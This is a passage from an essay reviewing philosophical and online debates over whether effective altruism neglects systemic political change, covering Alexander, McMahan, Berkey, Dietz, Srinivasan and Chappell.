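If the possible good and harm are equal, the campaign does more good than harm on average whenever p is above one half. If the harm would be a hundred times as large as the good, p must be above 100/101, or about 99 per cent. Bob's pessimism depends on the second case being typical of politics. To check this, he would have to count both successes and failures and compare their sizes.

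His readers offered some examples of successful systemic change. One wrote that political changes in China had lifted more people out of poverty than all the charity of the twentieth century. Kaj Sotala disputed the claim that Marx's influence had produced nothing good, arguing that the Nordic welfare states owe something to social democrats who split from Marxism. Another commenter thought this gave Marx too much credit, because Bismarck had more or less invented the welfare state and British socialism owed more to Methodism.

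China belongs on both sides of the count, since the same Communist Party presided over the famine of the Great Leap Forward and the later growth. One commenter, summarising Ronald Coase and Ning Wang's account of that growth, said the reforms worked because Deng Xiaoping knew that he didn't know what change was needed. The government tolerated experiments it disapproved of, such as illegal semi-private farming, and was willing to be proved wrong. Real income per person rose twentyfold between Mao's death and 2010. If this account is right, whether a change can be tried on a small scale matters more than whether anybody opposes it. This fits Wiblin's preference for gradual reform better than Bob's advice to avoid contests.

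A reader named Sam noticed that Bob argues like foreign aid sceptics, who list failed projects and conclude that aid is a bad idea. Effective altruists answer them by finding out which projects work. Sam thought effective altruists should do the same for political change, starting with questions such as how large a change to attempt and how to experiment safely.

### Values the market misses

Alexander later added a note to the top of the Slate Star Codex post, in which he said that after reading the comments he was no longer sure he agreed with Part I. He singled out a comment on morality by a reader called Buck.

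Buck thought it obvious that the market in good causes is sometimes inefficient, mainly because Buck was a utilitarian and most people aren't. Most other people care more about those close to them in time, place and kind of mind, and Buck rejected all three preferences. For someone with Buck's values, causes that help foreigners, animals or future generations will be underfunded even if everyone else is clever and well informed. Buck cited the small sums spent on reducing existential risk and the gap between donations to local and international charities.

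Alexander replied that this depends on whether moral realism, the view that moral questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone thinks, is true. If it is false, Buck knows better than anyone what Buck values and can pursue it. If it is true, Bob's challenge still applies, because Buck must explain why the majority is more likely to be mistaken than Buck is.

Even if Buck is right, the argument supports only some kinds of politics. It gives effective altruists a reason to campaign for those voters overlook, such as farm animals or foreigners harmed by a rich country's trade rules. It doesn't help with a dispute like the one over communism, in which both sides may want workers to prosper but disagree about how to achieve that. It also relies on the impartial standpoint that Srinivasan distrusts, so she would have trouble endorsing it, even though it gives effective altruists a good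 reason to do some of the political work she wants.

### The cost to the movement

In Part II, Alexander argues that taking political positions would damage the movement even if the positions were correct. His example is open borders, which by his figure only 7 per cent of Americans fully supported. Some supporters were sharing jokes that portrayed anyone who disagreed as a stupid bigot. A newcomer who wanted to feed the hungry but opposed open borders would find that their future colleagues despised them. He argues that effective altruists would work against each other if they divided over an issue, and that if they agreed, their consensus would intimidate anyone who disagreed.

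The problem grows with each position the movement takes. Suppose 70 per cent of people accept any given position, and their views on different issues are unrelated. If the movement takes ten positions, only about 3 per cent of people (0.7^10) would accept them all. In reality, people's political views are correlated, so more than 3 per cent would remain, but most of them would probably have the same politics.

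Alexander cited a dispute over food at a recent effective altruism conference as evidence that the movement was already fragile. The conference had promised vegetarian food but added meat at the last minute, and several people threatened to leave the movement. Buck corrected Alexander's first description of the episode, explaining that people had bought $400 tickets on the understanding that the food would be vegan, and felt that the organisers had lied to them. The dispute was therefore partly about a broken promise, which could upset members of any group. Still, one reader commented that the fight had made them never want to hear about effective altruism again.

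Alexander also feared that a political movement would lose what made it distinctive and become another think tank like the Brookings Institution. He wrote that if everyone gave 10 per cent of their income to effective charities, the money would be more than enough to end world poverty, but if everyone became very interested in systemic change, there would probably be a civil war. A commenter replied that the recommended charities would run out of uses for the money almost at once. GiveWell had recently estimated that GiveDirectly could use at most $40 million more. The commenter expected much the same conflict over what to do with the rest. Alexander's comparison assumes that giving can grow enormously without raising political questions, which is doubtful.

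In his later note, Alexander still thought Part II was right, but he accepted that other benefits might outweigh the drawback. Avoiding politics can also put people off, as it did Srinivasan. But she set up a donation to GiveDirectly while reading MacAskill's book, which is some evidence for Alexander's view that uncontroversial causes can attract people who would never agree about capitalism.

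## Philosophers' replies, from Jeff McMahan in 2016 to the exchange of 2023

Todd and Alexander argued mostly about what effective altruists should do with their money and time. Academic philosophers asked whether Srinivasan's objections applied to the movement's basic ideas. Jeff McMahan, who was White's Professor of Moral Philosophy at Oxford when he wrote *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism*, thought they did not.

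McMahan answered Srinivasan together with two other critics, John Gray and Nakul Krishna, and traced much of their criticism to the British philosopher Bernard Williams. In the 1970s Williams attacked utilitarianism, the theory that we should produce the greatest total good, counting everyone equally. A utilitarian must accept that her own projects and attachments matter no more than anybody else's. Williams thought anyone who really accepted this would give up what made her life worth living.

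McMahan replied that effective altruism doesn't depend on utilitarianism, though he granted that many or even most of its adherents are utilitarians. Singer's argument about the drowning child starts from a single intuition that nearly everyone shares. Peter Unger argued more systematically for the same conclusion in *Living High and Letting Die*, and explicitly declined to rely on any moral theory. Neither assumed that we must give everyone's well-being equal weight. McMahan concluded that critics have to find a mistake in these arguments, not just repeat Williams's criticisms.

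He is right about the duty to give, but effective altruists make further claims. The drowning child example may persuade you to save lives when doing so requires little sacrifice. It doesn't show that you must rank charities and choose the best, or that you should weigh the interests of people in the distant future against those of people who have malaria now. Effective altruists usually defend these claims from an impartial standpoint. MacAskill relied on that standpoint when he decided against giving to the fistula hospital, so Srinivasan was criticising reasoning he had actually used.

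### Would it also excuse killing?

McMahan's most ambitious argument is that the reasoning of Williams's followers would sometimes excuse killing too. If having my own life and projects frees me from the moral reason to save a stranger, he argues, it should also free me from the reason not to kill her, so long as killing her matters as much to my projects as not having to save her. Suppose I refuse to spend £3,000 on saving a stranger, and my only excuse is that I need the money to finish a film. The same excuse should work if I kill someone to get the £3,000.

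This is a good argument against anyone who uses the value of a personal life only to limit what morality demands. But Srinivasan also uses that value to forbid acts that a calculation of benefits might allow. In a passage that McMahan himself quotes, she says that you shouldn't deal in subprime mortgages or profit from exploited labour, even if the good effects would outweigh the bad, for the same reason that you should console your bereaved friend: "it's your life, and it matters, morally speaking, what you do with it". If her view rules out selling bad mortgages for the greater good, it would hardly permit killing for the sake of a film.

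A commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum's copy of *Philosophical Critiques of Effective Altruism* made a related point. The commenter thought that giving to effective charities was probably obligatory but that impartial morality was probably false. On the commenter's reading, most of these critics hold a different view of morality rather than wanting exemptions from an impartial one. On this view, morality is mainly about being a good person, who cares most for family and neighbours, has some concern for people far away and treats others justly. Such a view already gives people reasons not to kill strangers.

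McMahan's argument does have some force against another part of Srinivasan's essay. As the philosopher Brian Berkey noted in *The Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2017), she appears to accept that you may give to a guide-dog charity if you feel especially connected to its cause. If so, she needs a reason why an attachment can permit you to give less effectively but can't permit you to harm someone. The distinction between harming people and failing to help them would provide that reason, and her mortgage example suggests that she accepts it, but she doesn't defend it in the essay.

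### The doctor and the war

McMahan agrees with Srinivasan that effective altruists take other people's behaviour as given, but thinks they are right to do so. "I am neither a community nor a state," he writes, arguing that he can decide only what he himself will do, in light of what others will actually do.

McMahan had helped answer this argument before. In 1997 Martha Nussbaum reviewed Unger's book for the London Review of Books. She asked what would happen if everyone took his advice and gave most of their wealth to groups like Oxfam, and she described a world ruled by Oxfam. Unger published a response, which McMahan co-wrote but did not sign. In it, Unger said he was advising individual readers in a world where most rich people give next to nothing and will go on doing so.

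That deals with Nussbaum's imagined world, but it is less convincing as an answer to Srinivasan. In a stag hunt, what the other hunter does depends partly on what he expects of you, so you can't treat his decision as fixed and respond to it. McMahan accepts that an individual could work on changing institutions, but warns that they may be substantially less likely to make a difference that way. He doesn't say how much larger the difference might be, which we would also need to know to compare the two options.

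McMahan would like some people to help the poor directly while others work for political change. He says that condemning the first group for not joining the second is like blaming a doctor who treats war victims for not working on the causes of war. He also fears that if ordinary people come to believe that poverty is a job for classes and states, they will be content to do nothing about it themselves.

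Nobody should blame the doctor in McMahan's comparison, but that defends only individual donors. Srinivasan, a donor herself, didn't blame them. She was criticising a movement that advises people where they can do the most good. If ten thousand volunteers arrive in a war zone and the organisers make all of them medics, the organisers may have made a mistake even if no medic is to blame.

McMahan's closing concession further weakens the comparison. He found nothing in the philosophers' criticisms to change his mind, but he thought some of the objections from development economists were forceful, and cited Emily Clough and Angus Deaton. According to these objections, charities can get in the way of more effective work by governments. Aid can also relieve enough misery to keep popular discontent at a level that a dictator can contain, and if donors pay for what the state should provide, he can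 spend his own revenue on soldiers and weapons. McMahan called these claims serious and empirical, and said that effective altruists should not ignore them. Similarly, a doctor whose treatment helped to prolong the war would have to think about its causes.

He was much less patient with the philosophers. He described their commentaries as often "derisive and contemptuous in tone yet weak in argument", and took the mockery as a sign of bad faith, since the critics shared the goal of relieving poverty. He also disliked critics who mention their own donations in passing, probably referring to Srinivasan. Her essay does contain a good deal of teasing, but whether she argued in good faith does not affect whether she was right. McMahan had himself complained that the critics' objections were too often ad hominem.

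McMahan's complaint about common sense is better. Srinivasan sometimes treats a conflict with our everyday sense of ethical life as an objection in itself. McMahan replies that abolitionists, campaigners for women's suffrage and opponents of vivisection all met ridicule from people who could not imagine that the common sense of their day was wrong. This shows that Srinivasan needs a further argument, but not that MacAskill is right, because plenty of ideas that offended common sense were false.

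### Berkey's dilemma

Berkey concentrated on the institutional critique. He argued that no version of it is both plausible and inconsistent with effective altruism's core commitments. The philosopher Alexander Dietz, in *Effective Altruism and Collective Obligations* (2019), summarised the argument as a dilemma:

- If your efforts would help to bring about a valuable reform, working for it may well be the most good you can do. Effective altruists should then recommend it, and if they overlook it they are failing by their own standards.
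- If your efforts would achieve nothing, perhaps because too few other people support the reform, it is unreasonable to say that you should spend your money there instead of on people you could actually help.

Most campaigns fall somewhere in between, because one more supporter slightly raises the chance of success. Berkey thinks your reason to join gets weaker as success becomes less likely. He finds it implausible that the demands of justice stay just as strong when success is very unlikely, though a critic could insist that they do.

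The dilemma is a strong defence of a point Srinivasan had mostly conceded, since she accepted that effective altruists could in principle support a revolution. Berkey says his argument does not rule out that all effective altruists should be devoting most of their time and resources to institutional reform. If that is true, his argument would still be sound, but her complaint about the movement's behaviour would be devastating. He also admits that effective altruists' public outreach can give the impression that they favour safe, proven ways of doing good over long shots.

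In a footnote, Berkey argues that effective altruists who fund work on existential risk clearly accept that a small chance of an enormous benefit can be worth more than a near-certain smaller one, so they should be open to ambitious political reforms too. He suspects that many of the critics think work on existential risk is misguided. If so, they have to explain why a political long shot should take priority over bed nets when other long shots shouldn't. Srinivasan could answer that political movements have sometimes succeeded, whereas there is no record of averted extinctions to examine. This would give her a reason to trust some political estimates more than others, but she would then be comparing probabilities, which she had said was of little use in politics.

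Berkey adds that institutional reform takes a long time, so many of the people it helps will not be today's poor. He infers that respect for today's poor can't require us to pursue reform instead of helping them. That seems right, but it is no reason to prefer existential risk research to reform, since most of the people that research is meant to benefit haven't been born.

### What we should do together

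Dietz thought critics could escape the dilemma by talking about groups. In his example, two donors each choose between GiveDirectly and a campaign to remove immigration restrictions. A donation to GiveDirectly lifts one person out of poverty. The campaign lifts millions if both donors support it, and achieves nothing if only one does. If both give to GiveDirectly, each does the most good possible given the other's choice, yet together they help two people when they could have helped millions.

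Todd had called this problem a stag hunt, and Dietz traces it to work by the philosophers Allan Gibbard and Donald Regan on utilitarianism. He concludes that a group can have an obligation to do the most good it can, in addition to its members' individual obligations. He thinks effective altruists are right about what each person should do, but that their philosophy is incomplete because it leaves out what they should do collectively.

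The two obligations never conflict. Regan had shown that whenever a group does the best it can, each member has also done the best he could. If one member could have improved the outcome by acting differently, the group could have too, by including that action in its plan. But each member can do the best he can without the group doing the best it can, as the two donors show.

Dietz's example is less troubling for effective altruists than he suggests, because his donors seem to know exactly what the other will do. Suppose the campaign would lift 2 million people out of poverty, and let q be the probability that the other donor supports it. If you switch from GiveDirectly to the campaign, you give up one person for certain and gain 2 million with probability q. Your expected gain is

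2,000,000q − 1,

so you should switch whenever q is above 1 in 2 million. Two donors who calculated expected value in the ordinary way would both support the campaign unless each was almost certain that the other wouldn't. The difficulty is more serious when a campaign needs thousands of supporters, since a few unexpected donors then make no difference.

It is also hard to see how a collective obligation would change what anybody does if everyone's individual obligations stay the same. Dietz suggests that effective altruists could use what economists call team reasoning. A team reasoner asks what the group should do and then does her part, rather than asking what she should do given the others' choices. A cautious team reasoner does her part only if she expects the others to do theirs. This keeps her from wasting her donation, but it means somebody still has to create that expectation.

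Dietz did not claim to know whether effective altruists were missing such opportunities. Members of Giving What We Can had donated about $25 million when he wrote, and he considered whether they might have done more good by spending it to oppose Brexit or Donald Trump's 2016 campaign. He doubted that $25 million would have changed either result, given that Hillary Clinton outspent Trump by about $370 million and lost. He expected the problem to persist as the movement grew, because effective altruists look for neglected causes and political campaigns tend to get plenty of attention.

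Berkey replied in *Collective Obligations and the Institutional Critique of Effective Altruism* (2019) that this wasn't what the critics had meant. They appear to think that effective altruists are wrong about what individuals should do, which Dietz doesn't claim. This is a fair point about the critics in general, but Dietz's proposal fits Srinivasan's charge of individualism rather well.

Berkey also denied that effective altruism is incomplete. It is a social movement, and he thinks its members must already be ready to cooperate and pool resources with others who want to do the most good. Regan and another philosopher, Robert Goodin, can explain this requirement without assuming that groups have obligations of their own, so the movement needn't take a side on that question. Berkey may well be right about the theory, but in practice being ready to cooperate with other effective altruists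 is of limited use when a reform depends on voters and trade unions who have never heard of them.

Other philosophers criticized effective altruists' working methods. In *Effective Altruism and Systemic Change*, Antonin Broi found Dietz's version of the objection less promising than it seemed. His own version criticized assumptions used in effective altruist research, including that each extra dollar spent on a cause does less good than the last. In politics, an extra dollar can do more good than the last. If a campaign needs $10 million to win, the first $9 million may achieve nothing, and the last million is worth far more than an evaluator who assumed falling returns would guess.

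The forum post *My new article on EA and the systemic change objection* argues that effective altruists underrate speculative social analysis because it is speculative, and so risk choosing measures that preserve the system behind the problem. This objection avoids Berkey's dilemma by accepting its first half. On this view, effective altruists have the right goal but get the wrong answer because they leave out evidence.

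### Principles or practice

Srinivasan returned to the subject in her foreword to Adams, Crary and Gruen's *The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does* (2023), a collection of critical essays mainly about effective altruists' work on animal welfare. She asks readers to judge effective altruism as an "actually existing social formation". A political critic, she argues, should consider both what a movement says about itself and what it does, including whom it empowers and whom it silences. She also goes further than she did in 2015, saying that some critics have made powerful arguments against the movement's core principles.

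The case of Sam Bankman-Fried shows why the distinction between principles and practice matters. He was one of effective altruism's biggest donors until his cryptocurrency exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and a jury later convicted him of fraud. His crimes don't show that donors should stop comparing charities by their results, but they bear on whether the movement had good judgement about money and power, since it encouraged people to get rich in order to give and celebrated him for doing so. Berkey's defence of the core commitments doesn't help answer that question.

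Effective altruists tell other charities that only results count, so they can hardly answer criticism of their own results by pointing to their principles. But judging the movement by its results also requires the kind of calculation that Srinivasan distrusted in 2015. She asks whether effective altruism might have "systematically harmed those it promised to help", though she does not claim that it has. To find out, someone would have to weigh the harms against the benefits, including the lives saved by bed nets, and ask what the donors would otherwise have done with their money.

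She charges more specifically that effective altruists have found little worth learning in the long struggles of workers, women, people of colour, disabled people, prisoners and colonised peoples. At best, she says, they treat these movements as failed or inefficient attempts to do good. This is too sweeping, since McMahan had held up abolitionists and suffrage campaigners as the vanguard of moral progress. But he admired them for seeing past the common sense of their time, and said nothing about how they organised or won. Srinivasan wants effective altruists to learn from the movements' politics, and his article supports her on that point more than it refutes her.

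In his 2023 *Review of The Good It Promises, the Harm It Does*, Richard Yetter Chappell, a philosopher sympathetic to effective altruism, was scathing about the book. He wrote that its contributors list harms, mostly to activists who had lost out on grants, but never compare them with the gains to others. One contributor pointed out that people were eating more animal products even though effective altruist funders had given over $144 million to animal welfare, and concluded that the funders had failed. Chappell replied that the money might have slowed the increase. He is right that the rise in consumption doesn't settle whether the funders failed, because the relevant comparison is with what people would have eaten without the campaigns.

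Chappell also seized on the editors' statement that effective altruism lacks the resources to criticise capitalism fundamentally. He thought this sounded like a confession that their alternative wouldn't make people or animals better off. If it would, he argued, they could defend it as a risk worth taking for its high expected value, as effective altruists defend work on existential risk. This repeats the first half of Berkey's dilemma, and it doesn't answer a critic who thinks nobody can estimate that value, or one who cares about justice for its own sake. The book contains evidence that the disagreement about justice is real. Lori Gruen quotes MacAskill as saying that effective altruists were unlikely to focus on rectifying an injustice if they could do more good overall by leaving it in place. Gruen took this to show that they can't recognise injustice as bad. Chappell answered, correctly,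 that a thing can be bad without taking priority over everything else. Still, MacAskill's remark suggests that effective altruists' choices would not often change if they included justice in the calculation, as Srinivasan had said they could.

Chappell made an exception for a chapter on campaigns for cage-free eggs. The chapter argues that animal charities in India steer conscientious shoppers away from traditional farms, where the birds roam freely, and towards factory-farmed cage-free eggs, which are only slightly better than ordinary factory-farmed ones. He thought effective altruists should take such evidence into account. The chapter is also a good example of what Srinivasan had asked for, because it judges the campaigns by their effects in a particular place, and a committed utilitarian could accept its conclusion.

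The review doesn't discuss her foreword. A commenter on the forum noticed this and quoted the passage about liberation movements, calling it a fairly powerful critique, though far from enough to show that effective altruism is bad as currently practised. Chappell's points about trade-offs and his defence of economic growth don't answer this critique, because a movement could be right about both and still have something to learn from people who changed laws that most of their contemporaries accepted.

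By then, some writers on each side had stopped expecting to persuade the other. In *The Poverty of Effective Altruism*, published in Oxford Public Philosophy, the philosopher Dan Boscov-Ellen praised the book as devastating and wrote that we shouldn't expect the movement's leading thinkers to change their views in response to good criticism. He thought effective altruism had won over philanthropists because it was good for business. Chappell thought many of the contributors would have written the same things whether the evidence favoured effective altruism or went strongly against it. Each may be right about some of his opponents, but neither claim is evidence about whether the bed nets or the campaigns did more good.

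Chappell withdrew one of his criticisms. He had quoted a chapter by Matthew Halteman as calling it morally ill-advised to spend tens of millions on a speculative project, and accused the chapter of ignoring opposing arguments. Halteman pointed out in the comments that his sentence began "One might object that", and that he had cited Bostrom, MacAskill and Ord on the other side. Chappell apologised and deleted the passage. Another commenter then argued that the chapter did go on to defend the objection.
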